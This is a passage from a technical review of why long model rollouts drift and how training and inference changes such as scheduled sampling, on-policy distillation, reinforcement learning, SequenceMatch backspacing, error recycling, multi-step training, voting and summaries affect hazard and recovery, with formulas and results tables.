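The rollouts also have to be independent. Singh withdrew an early result after finding that 3,200 overlapping trajectories came from only four independent ones. Comparing training methods, rather than individual trained models, also requires several training runs per method, no matter how many rollouts each model gets. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations, differing only in their random seeds, started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts.

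Picking the best of many checkpoints adds another source of error. If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50%, there is a 68% chance that at least one of them succeeds in 8 or more of its 10 rollouts. The selected checkpoint should therefore be scored only on a second set of rollouts. Even a long run of successes doesn't rule out rare failures. After 300 rollouts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

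## Which changes to training and inference keep long rollouts on course?

Careful checkpoint selection helps only if training has produced a good checkpoint. In the earlier two-state chain, more rollouts end well if fewer go off course (lower hazard), if more of those return (better recovery), or if rollouts are shorter, so that an error affects fewer later steps. Weight averaging and truncation mainly lower the hazard. Most other remedies use the model's own output in training.

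### Mixing generated tokens into real text

At each position of a training text, scheduled sampling gives the model the real previous token with probability p, and otherwise a token drawn from the model's own predictions. In both cases the model has to predict the real next token. The probability p starts at 1, which is ordinary teacher forcing, and is gradually lowered, because an untrained model's samples are mostly noise.

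Bengio and colleagues tested the method on image captions, where it raised the BLEU-4 score from 28.8 to 30.6, and their system won a captioning competition in 2015. Replacing real tokens with uniformly random ones, instead of the model's own, raised the score to 29.2, so part of the benefit may come from noise of any kind. A model that always trained on its own samples scored 11.2. The method also raised accuracy in parsing sentences into grammatical trees from 86.5 to 88.1.

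The method's weakness is that the target stays the same when the prefix changes. Take the training text "I took a long walk". If the coin flip replaces "long" with the model's prediction, "walk", the prefix becomes "I took a walk" but the target is still "walk". The model then learns to write "I took a walk walk", which is the mistake the method is meant to prevent.

Huszár proved that this can make a wrong model optimal, even with unlimited data. For a text of two tokens, suppose the model already draws the first token with the right frequencies. When the coin replaces that token, the second token of the real text has nothing to do with the replacement. The best prediction in those cases ignores the prefix, and the best prediction overall is a mixture:

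$$Q(x_2 \mid x_1) = p\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) + (1-p)\,P(x_2)$$

For example, a source might produce AA half the time and BB half the time. If scheduled sampling feeds the model the true previous token with probability p = 0.5, the best model follows A with another A only 75% of the time. A quarter of its texts are AB or BA, which the source never produces, whereas plain likelihood training would produce none. As p approaches zero, the best model ignores the prefix and learns only how common each token is at each position.

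Huszár's argument gives a second explanation for why the model that always sampled failed. Bengio and colleagues thought the task was too hard to learn that way, but on his account the objective would have been wrong even if learning had succeeded. Huszár suspects that the successful captioning system stopped training before it reached the bad optimum. The bias should also be small when the input nearly determines the output, as in parsing, because the real continuation is then almost the same whatever token came before.

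### A teacher that scores the student's own text

DAgger avoids the wrong targets by asking an expert what to do in the states the learner actually reaches. On-policy distillation does this for text, with a stronger model as the expert:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes its own next-token distribution at every position.
3. Training moves the student's distributions towards the teacher's at those positions.

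The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence. With Q as the student and P now standing for the teacher, the chain rule splits it into steps, as *OPRD* (2026) sets out:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim Q}\Big[D\big(Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Every prefix in this sum comes from the student, while every prefix in the teacher-forcing loss comes from the data.

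Computing each term exactly requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For a 32,000-token response and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 1.6 billion numbers per model, and *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies memory as a bottleneck for long responses. A version that uses less memory scores only the token the student drew. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines that score as the teacher's log probability minus the student's. Suppose the student has written "I took a walk" and assigns a second "walk" a probability of 0.05, while the teacher assigns it 0.0001. If the student draws it, the score is −6.2 and training makes the word less likely there. A full stop with a probability of 0.6 under the teacher and 0.3 under the student scores +0.7. Unlike scheduled sampling, this method gives a sensible target after the student's own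 words.

The case for training this way doesn't need to rest on the worst-case arithmetic. Total variation distance is the largest difference in how often the student and teacher produce any given kind of text. Over whole texts of length L, it is at most εL, where ε is the average distance at one step on the teacher's prefixes. The same limit applies to a single score for a whole text. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) argues that this distance can grow with the square of L if the student trains only on the teacher's text, which is too pessimistic.

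In *DistillLens*, students trained on their own text (on-policy training) gave better answers than students trained on fixed text, but trained more slowly. The test measured word overlap with reference answers to instructions, so it is weak evidence about rollouts of thousands of tokens. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) criticizes sampling from the student as computationally demanding and proposes a way to reduce exposure bias without it. *DistillLens* also reports that matching the networks' internal layers on fixed text reduced exposure bias, and that combining this with on-policy training brought a further gain. Sampling from the student is therefore probably not the only way to reduce exposure bias.

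*OPRD* describes on-policy distillation as eliminating the exposure-bias gap. That holds for the prefixes the student produces in training, but a user may bring unfamiliar prompts or ask for longer responses. The teacher's probabilities may also be a poor guide after a garbled prefix, which is as unusual an input for the teacher as for the student. The central point of Song and Zheng's (2026) review, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, is that the method depends on guidance that stays reliable and learnable as the student changes. In the looping response described earlier, a teacher took over just before the student's final loop and made progress, which is encouraging but is only a single case.

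Reverse KL also reduces diversity, because it puts little direct pressure on the student to produce good answers it never samples. The student may then write fewer bad continuations but also fewer kinds of good ones, much as it would with a restricted sampler. To counter this, *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) adds a forward-KL term, which gives feedback on tokens the student did not sample.

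### Rewarding the whole output

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The model writes several answers, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes the better answers more likely. If R(x) is the score of a text, the direction of the update is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[R(x)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla \ln Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

Teacher forcing uses the same sum to raise the probability of a real text. But here the model has written the text, and the score determines how strongly to reinforce it. The model generated every prefix in the update, including those that contain its own mistakes.

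Rewarding the final result can teach a model to recover from its errors. If the model makes an error at step 300 and corrects it at step 400, it still earns full reward, and training reinforces the correction. This may partly explain why the thinking models in the running-sum experiment stayed accurate after wrong answers in their history.

The same update also reinforces the mistake at step 300, because one score covers the whole answer. Training needs many answers to separate the tokens that mattered from those that happened to accompany them. Teacher forcing provides a target at every position and on-policy distillation provides a score at every position, but an outcome reward may provide a single number for 10,000 tokens.

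The model also gets no signal from questions it always fails. A common method compares each answer with others to the same question. With eight answers per question and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about 99% of the groups contain no success, leaving nothing to reinforce. Pretraining and imitation first have to make the model good enough to succeed sometimes. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore start with filtered examples from a teacher, because malformed attempts can otherwise dominate the early rollouts. They also reward the intermediate states of each prediction, so the model learns from more than one score.

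Reinforcement learning also no longer trains the model to match the distribution of real text. If ten different proofs would pass the checker, a model that always writes the same one earns as much reward as a model that varies among all ten. Training this way also requires a score worth maximising, which is easy to obtain for a program with tests but much harder for an essay.

### Giving the model a way back

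A language model normally can't delete tokens it has generated. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon) gives GPT-2 a backspace action that erases the last token. An erased mistake is no longer in the model's context, so it can't influence later predictions.

Letting a model erase its errors could matter a great deal where the whole text has to be right. If a model with a 1% error rate per token immediately noticed and erased nine out of ten errors, the share of error-free 1,000-token texts would rise from 0.004% to 37%.

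To teach the backspace action, Cundy and Ermon occasionally insert a random token into real text, with a backspace as the correct next action. They also replace the usual loss with a chi-squared divergence between real text and an equal mixture of real text and the model's own samples, which penalizes unnatural samples more than the usual loss does. The value of each token then depends partly on the prefix it leads to, so a token scores badly if that prefix is unlike real text.

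| Training of GPT-2 small | Perplexity on real text | MAUVE (similarity to human text) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 4.51 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood, with inserted errors and backspaces | 4.52 | 0.55 |
| SequenceMatch | 4.69 | 0.97 |

The loss on real text rose by 0.04 nats per token, but the generated text became far more similar to human writing. Training with the ordinary likelihood loss on text with inserted errors and backspaces hardly helped, so most of the improvement came from the new loss. The result is therefore stronger evidence for training on the model's own samples than for backspacing.

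Cundy and Ermon had the resources for only one training run per setting, and their model, GPT-2, is many generations old. Sampling during training is slow, though they save time by storing and reusing old samples. The inserted errors are also random words, which are easy to spot. A real model's mistakes are usually more plausible, and undoing one fifty tokens later would take fifty backspaces.

### Recycling errors in video

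Video models have a similar problem. Many generate clips of about five seconds, and each new clip starts from a frame of the last one. Training uses clean frames, so slight blur or colour shift in a generated frame puts the model in unfamiliar territory and the next clip gets worse. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Video Infinity*, fine-tune a model to repair this damage:

1. Take a clean clip and add errors the model has made before, leaving some inputs clean.
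2. Have the model predict the direction from the damaged input to the clean clip.
3. Estimate the resulting output in one step and subtract the clean version to find the model's new error.
4. Store the new error in a memory bank and use it to damage later inputs.

In videos of a single scene, the consistency of the main subject fell only from 98.1% at 50 seconds to 97.5% at 250 seconds. Wan 2.1, an open video model, fell from 87.0% to 80.0%, and FramePack, a method designed to limit drift, fell from 93.1% to 79.4%. Of the three kinds of error added during training, damage to the starting frame mattered most. In a shorter training run, leaving it out lowered consistency from 94.7% to 73.8%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by about one point or less.

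These tests don't justify the word "infinity", since the longest lasted five minutes. Even over that range, the version that can change scenes got worse with length, and its image-quality score fell from 62.4% to 57.7% between 50 and 250 seconds. The single-scene videos contained fairly little motion, and a nearly still video also scores well on consistency.

Error recycling resembles scheduled sampling, since both train the model to predict the real continuation from damaged input. It works better for video because a blurred frame of a dog still shows the same dog, so the clean clip remains the right target. In text, replacing "long" with "walk" changes what should come next. A text version would need either errors that leave the right continuation unchanged, such as typos, or a teacher to supply a new continuation.

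### Training through several steps

Simulators can train on longer stretches of their own output. The model predicts several steps in a row from its own predictions, and training compares each with what happened. For the four-legged robot simulator described earlier, eight-step training reduced the error at 368 steps.

Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a version of training that runs the model and the real environment side by side. At each step, the model predicts the real next state from its own previous predicted state. The test was a simple shooting game in which bullseyes move back and forth across the targets. The model's only input is the current screen, which doesn't show which way a centred bullseye is moving. The model with the lowest one-step error predicted badly from the odd screens that resulted, and the targets soon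 disappeared from its rollouts. Another model made the same mistakes on real screens but predicted sensibly from the odd screens that followed, and it was useful for planning.

However, longer training rollouts can make learning unstable. Talvitie trained one model for all steps on an easier version of the game that had fixed bullseyes and that a perfect model could predict exactly. Performance was good with short training rollouts but collapsed as they grew towards 15 steps. If a deep rollout has lost all its targets while the real screen still has them, training teaches the model that targets appear from nowhere. The model then produces stranger rollouts, which make worse training examples. Training a separate model for each depth breaks this cycle, because no model can change its own inputs, but it would be impractical for a 1,000-token rollout. Limiting the depth also helped, and the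 shortest training rollouts worked best in this experiment.

Talvitie also proved that the comparison can penalize a perfect model when the environment is random. If a coin is flipped once and then stays as it landed, the real coin and the simulated one disagree half the time, and when they do, every later prediction counts as wrong. Huszár found the same flaw in scheduled sampling, and the source that writes AA or BB behaves like this coin. Multi-step training therefore suits physics better than prose. It is also harder to apply to text because ordinary gradients can't pass back through the discrete choice of a token, as they can through a simulator's predicted numbers.

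*HERO* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five-step training on nine physical systems, including fluid flows, with rollouts of up to 200 steps. The table gives the error for two of these systems, relative to the size of the true field. Push-forward training and HERO both unroll five steps, but HERO adds a penalty when the current rollout is no better than a poor rollout from the same model, often one from earlier in training.

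| System and training | Error at step 1 | Error at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers equation, one step | 0.043 | 0.54 |
| Burgers equation, push-forward | 0.018 | 0.24 |
| Burgers equation, HERO | 0.017 | 0.15 |
| Turbulent 2D flow, one step | 0.045 | 13.6 |
| Turbulent 2D flow, push-forward | 0.035 | 6.3 |
| Turbulent 2D flow, HERO | 0.033 | 4.1 |

At step 200, the results come from another 2D flow under conditions that the models had not met in training. HERO's error ranged from 0.95 to 1.34, compared with 1.49 to 2.13 for push-forward training. But forecasting zero everywhere would give an error of 1, so HERO's forecasts were less bad rather than useful. (Two unrelated states of a turbulent flow can also differ by more than 1, so this measure can't show whether the late states are at least realistic.)

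HERO's extra benefit over push-forward training is also hard to explain. According to the paper's analysis, HERO's penalty only changes the weight of each training example. With the published settings, that weight can rise by at most 2%, yet HERO's error at step 100 is 34% to 62% lower than with push-forward training across the systems in the main results. The gain from push-forward training itself is easier to believe because it has a clear mechanism and agrees with the robot results.

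Unrolled training may also fail beyond the lengths it covers. *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models*, a video researcher's blog post, discusses Self-Forcing, which trains a video model on rollouts of about five seconds. In most scenarios, the model's videos collapse after about a dozen seconds. The author points out that errors after 30 seconds needn't resemble errors after five, and that the teacher model also covers only about five seconds. The author predicts that larger models with longer contexts will matter more than such training, because the best commercial models already extend videos robustly. That is plausible, but commercial developers change data, size and training together, so their success doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

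### Splitting a task, and why voting can fail

Some remedies change how software uses the model without changing the model itself. The million-step Towers of Hanoi run described earlier used a separate short prompt for each move and chose the move by voting among repeated answers. Separate prompts prevent self-conditioning, and voting lowers the chance of error at each step, provided that the right answer is the most common one.

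Suppose each answer is either right or one particular wrong answer, and the vote continues until one leads by k. If a single answer is right with probability a, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\big(\tfrac{1-a}{a}\big)^{k}}$$

| Single answer right | Right answer wins by 3 | Right answer wins by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 40% | 23% | 1.7% |
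| 25% | 3.6% | 0.002% |

If the model gets a step right less than 50% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. One such step is enough to ruin a long task. Suppose the model always gets 194 steps right and gets one other step right 40% of the time. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the model completes the task 23% of the time. If it must lead by ten, the model almost never does.

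*LEAD* found unusually hard steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which equal numbers of red and blue pieces swap sides along a row. With 13 pieces a side, it takes 195 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini almost always got most moves right, but with 12 or more pieces a side it got some moves wrong more than half the time, usually because it miscounted a long row of identical pieces. In the Towers of Hanoi, its error rate never exceeded 8% on any move with up to 12 disks. Each Hanoi disk has a different number, which makes the disks easier to copy. Other models failed on largely different moves, so combining models might help.

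The method in *LEAD* first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they differ, the model writes out eight-move rollouts, some starting from the current position and some from the one before it. The method discards any rollout that contradicts moves already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. This can work because a move that is hard at the start of a response may be easy in the middle. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when its response started with that move, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

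| Success of o4-mini | 11 pieces a side | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated moves, with voting | 76% | 16% | fails |
| *LEAD* | 100% | 56% | 76% |

At 13 pieces, a solution took about 7 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for voting on isolated moves and 460,000 for a single pass. The method still accepts a wrong answer if it is unanimous. To solve the puzzle with 17 pieces, GPT-5.2 needed 70 first-round answers per move and 44 million tokens per solution. The experiment deliberately ruled out tools, but in practice, having the model write a program to solve the puzzle would take far less computation. Splitting a task also requires someone to supply a strategy and a compact description of the current state, which few writing tasks allow.

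A related change is to predict many steps in one response. Wang and colleagues' model predicts how a text-based environment changes under a series of actions. It lists all the changes at once and ordinary code applies them, so there is no need to call the model once per action and feed back each predicted state. The code copies the unchanged facts, so the model can't corrupt them by rewriting them. When the researchers planted a false fact in the starting state, it persisted in the step-by-step version, but its effect faded in the single response. Ten actions ahead, their complete method beat the strongest baseline that worked from the raw history by 12% on one test and 9% on another.

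### Replacing a long history with a summary

Software can keep the context short even when a task has no clear steps. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) stop a reasoning model every 4,096 tokens. A second model summarises the reasoning in at most 512 tokens, and the first model continues from the question, the summaries and its last 128 tokens.

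They tested a shorter version of this on a list of 64 unrelated multiplications, using a small reasoning model.

| What the model sees after each cut | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything (no cuts) | 46.9% |
| Its last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| A summary from an untrained summariser | 72.9% |
| A summary from a trained summariser | 82.2% |
| A statement of its exact place in the list | 87.5% |

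When old text was kept, accuracy on the last problems fell below 5%, although no problem depended on an earlier one. Dropping old text alone gave about three quarters of the improvement that the trained summariser achieved. The rest came from tracking which problems were done.

Cao and Xie train the summariser without correct answers or a stronger model. They have the reasoning model continue from its full 4,096-token history, then reward summaries that lead it to predict nearly the same continuation. On 90 competition problems with a budget of 128,000 tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 63.3%, about 10 points more than without summaries. Loops of repeated text almost disappeared on the mathematics problems.

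A poor summary can do more harm than a long context. On Futoshiki, a number-grid puzzle, untrained summaries cut accuracy from 45.2% to 34.2%, while trained ones raised it slightly to 46.1%. A competing method, Reasoning Cache, makes several complete attempts and passes notes from each to the next. On Futoshiki, these notes sometimes included the false conclusion that the puzzle had no solution, and later attempts repeated it. Once the original reasoning is gone, a model is less likely to discover such an error.

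Reasoning Cache also failed on the late multiplications, for much the same reason that voting fails on a hard step. Each attempt ran long enough for the model to break down in the same place. After eight attempts and 128,000 tokens, accuracy on the last problems was only 28%. With the trained summaries, accuracy reached 80% using fewer than half as many tokens, because the summaries kept the context short within the attempt.

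### Hazard, recovery or length

| Remedy | Hazard | Recovery | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled sampling | Can rise, because the targets may be wrong | Probably better | Only real text |
| On-policy distillation | Lower | Better if the teacher handles the student's mistakes | A stronger model |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower | Better where corrections earn reward | A reliable score |
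| SequenceMatch | Lower | Better if the model notices errors | Samples during training |
| Error recycling | Little direct effect | Better | A target that stays right after the damage |
| Multi-step training | Varies | Better, if training stays stable | A nearly deterministic system |
| Isolated steps with votes | Lower, except on consistently wrong steps | None | A strategy and a compact state |
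| Summaries | Lower, because the context stays short | Worse if a summary keeps an error | A good summariser |

Only the methods in the last two rows shorten the rollout. They help most when long contexts cause the errors, and least when the model can't do a step at all.

For several of these remedies, it is partly guesswork how much they lower the hazard of error and how much they improve recovery, because most experiments report only the final result. In Talvitie's game, however, the two models made the same errors on real screens, so the difference between their rollouts must come from what happened after an error. Final scores for on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning don't separate the two effects. The distinction matters in practice because better recovery won't help an agent that has already sent a payment to the wrong account.

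A developer pays for training once, but extra computation at inference recurs with every task. The method in *LEAD* used about 15 times as many tokens as a single pass with isolated moves, which is reasonable for a rare task where an error would have serious consequences, but not for everyday chat.
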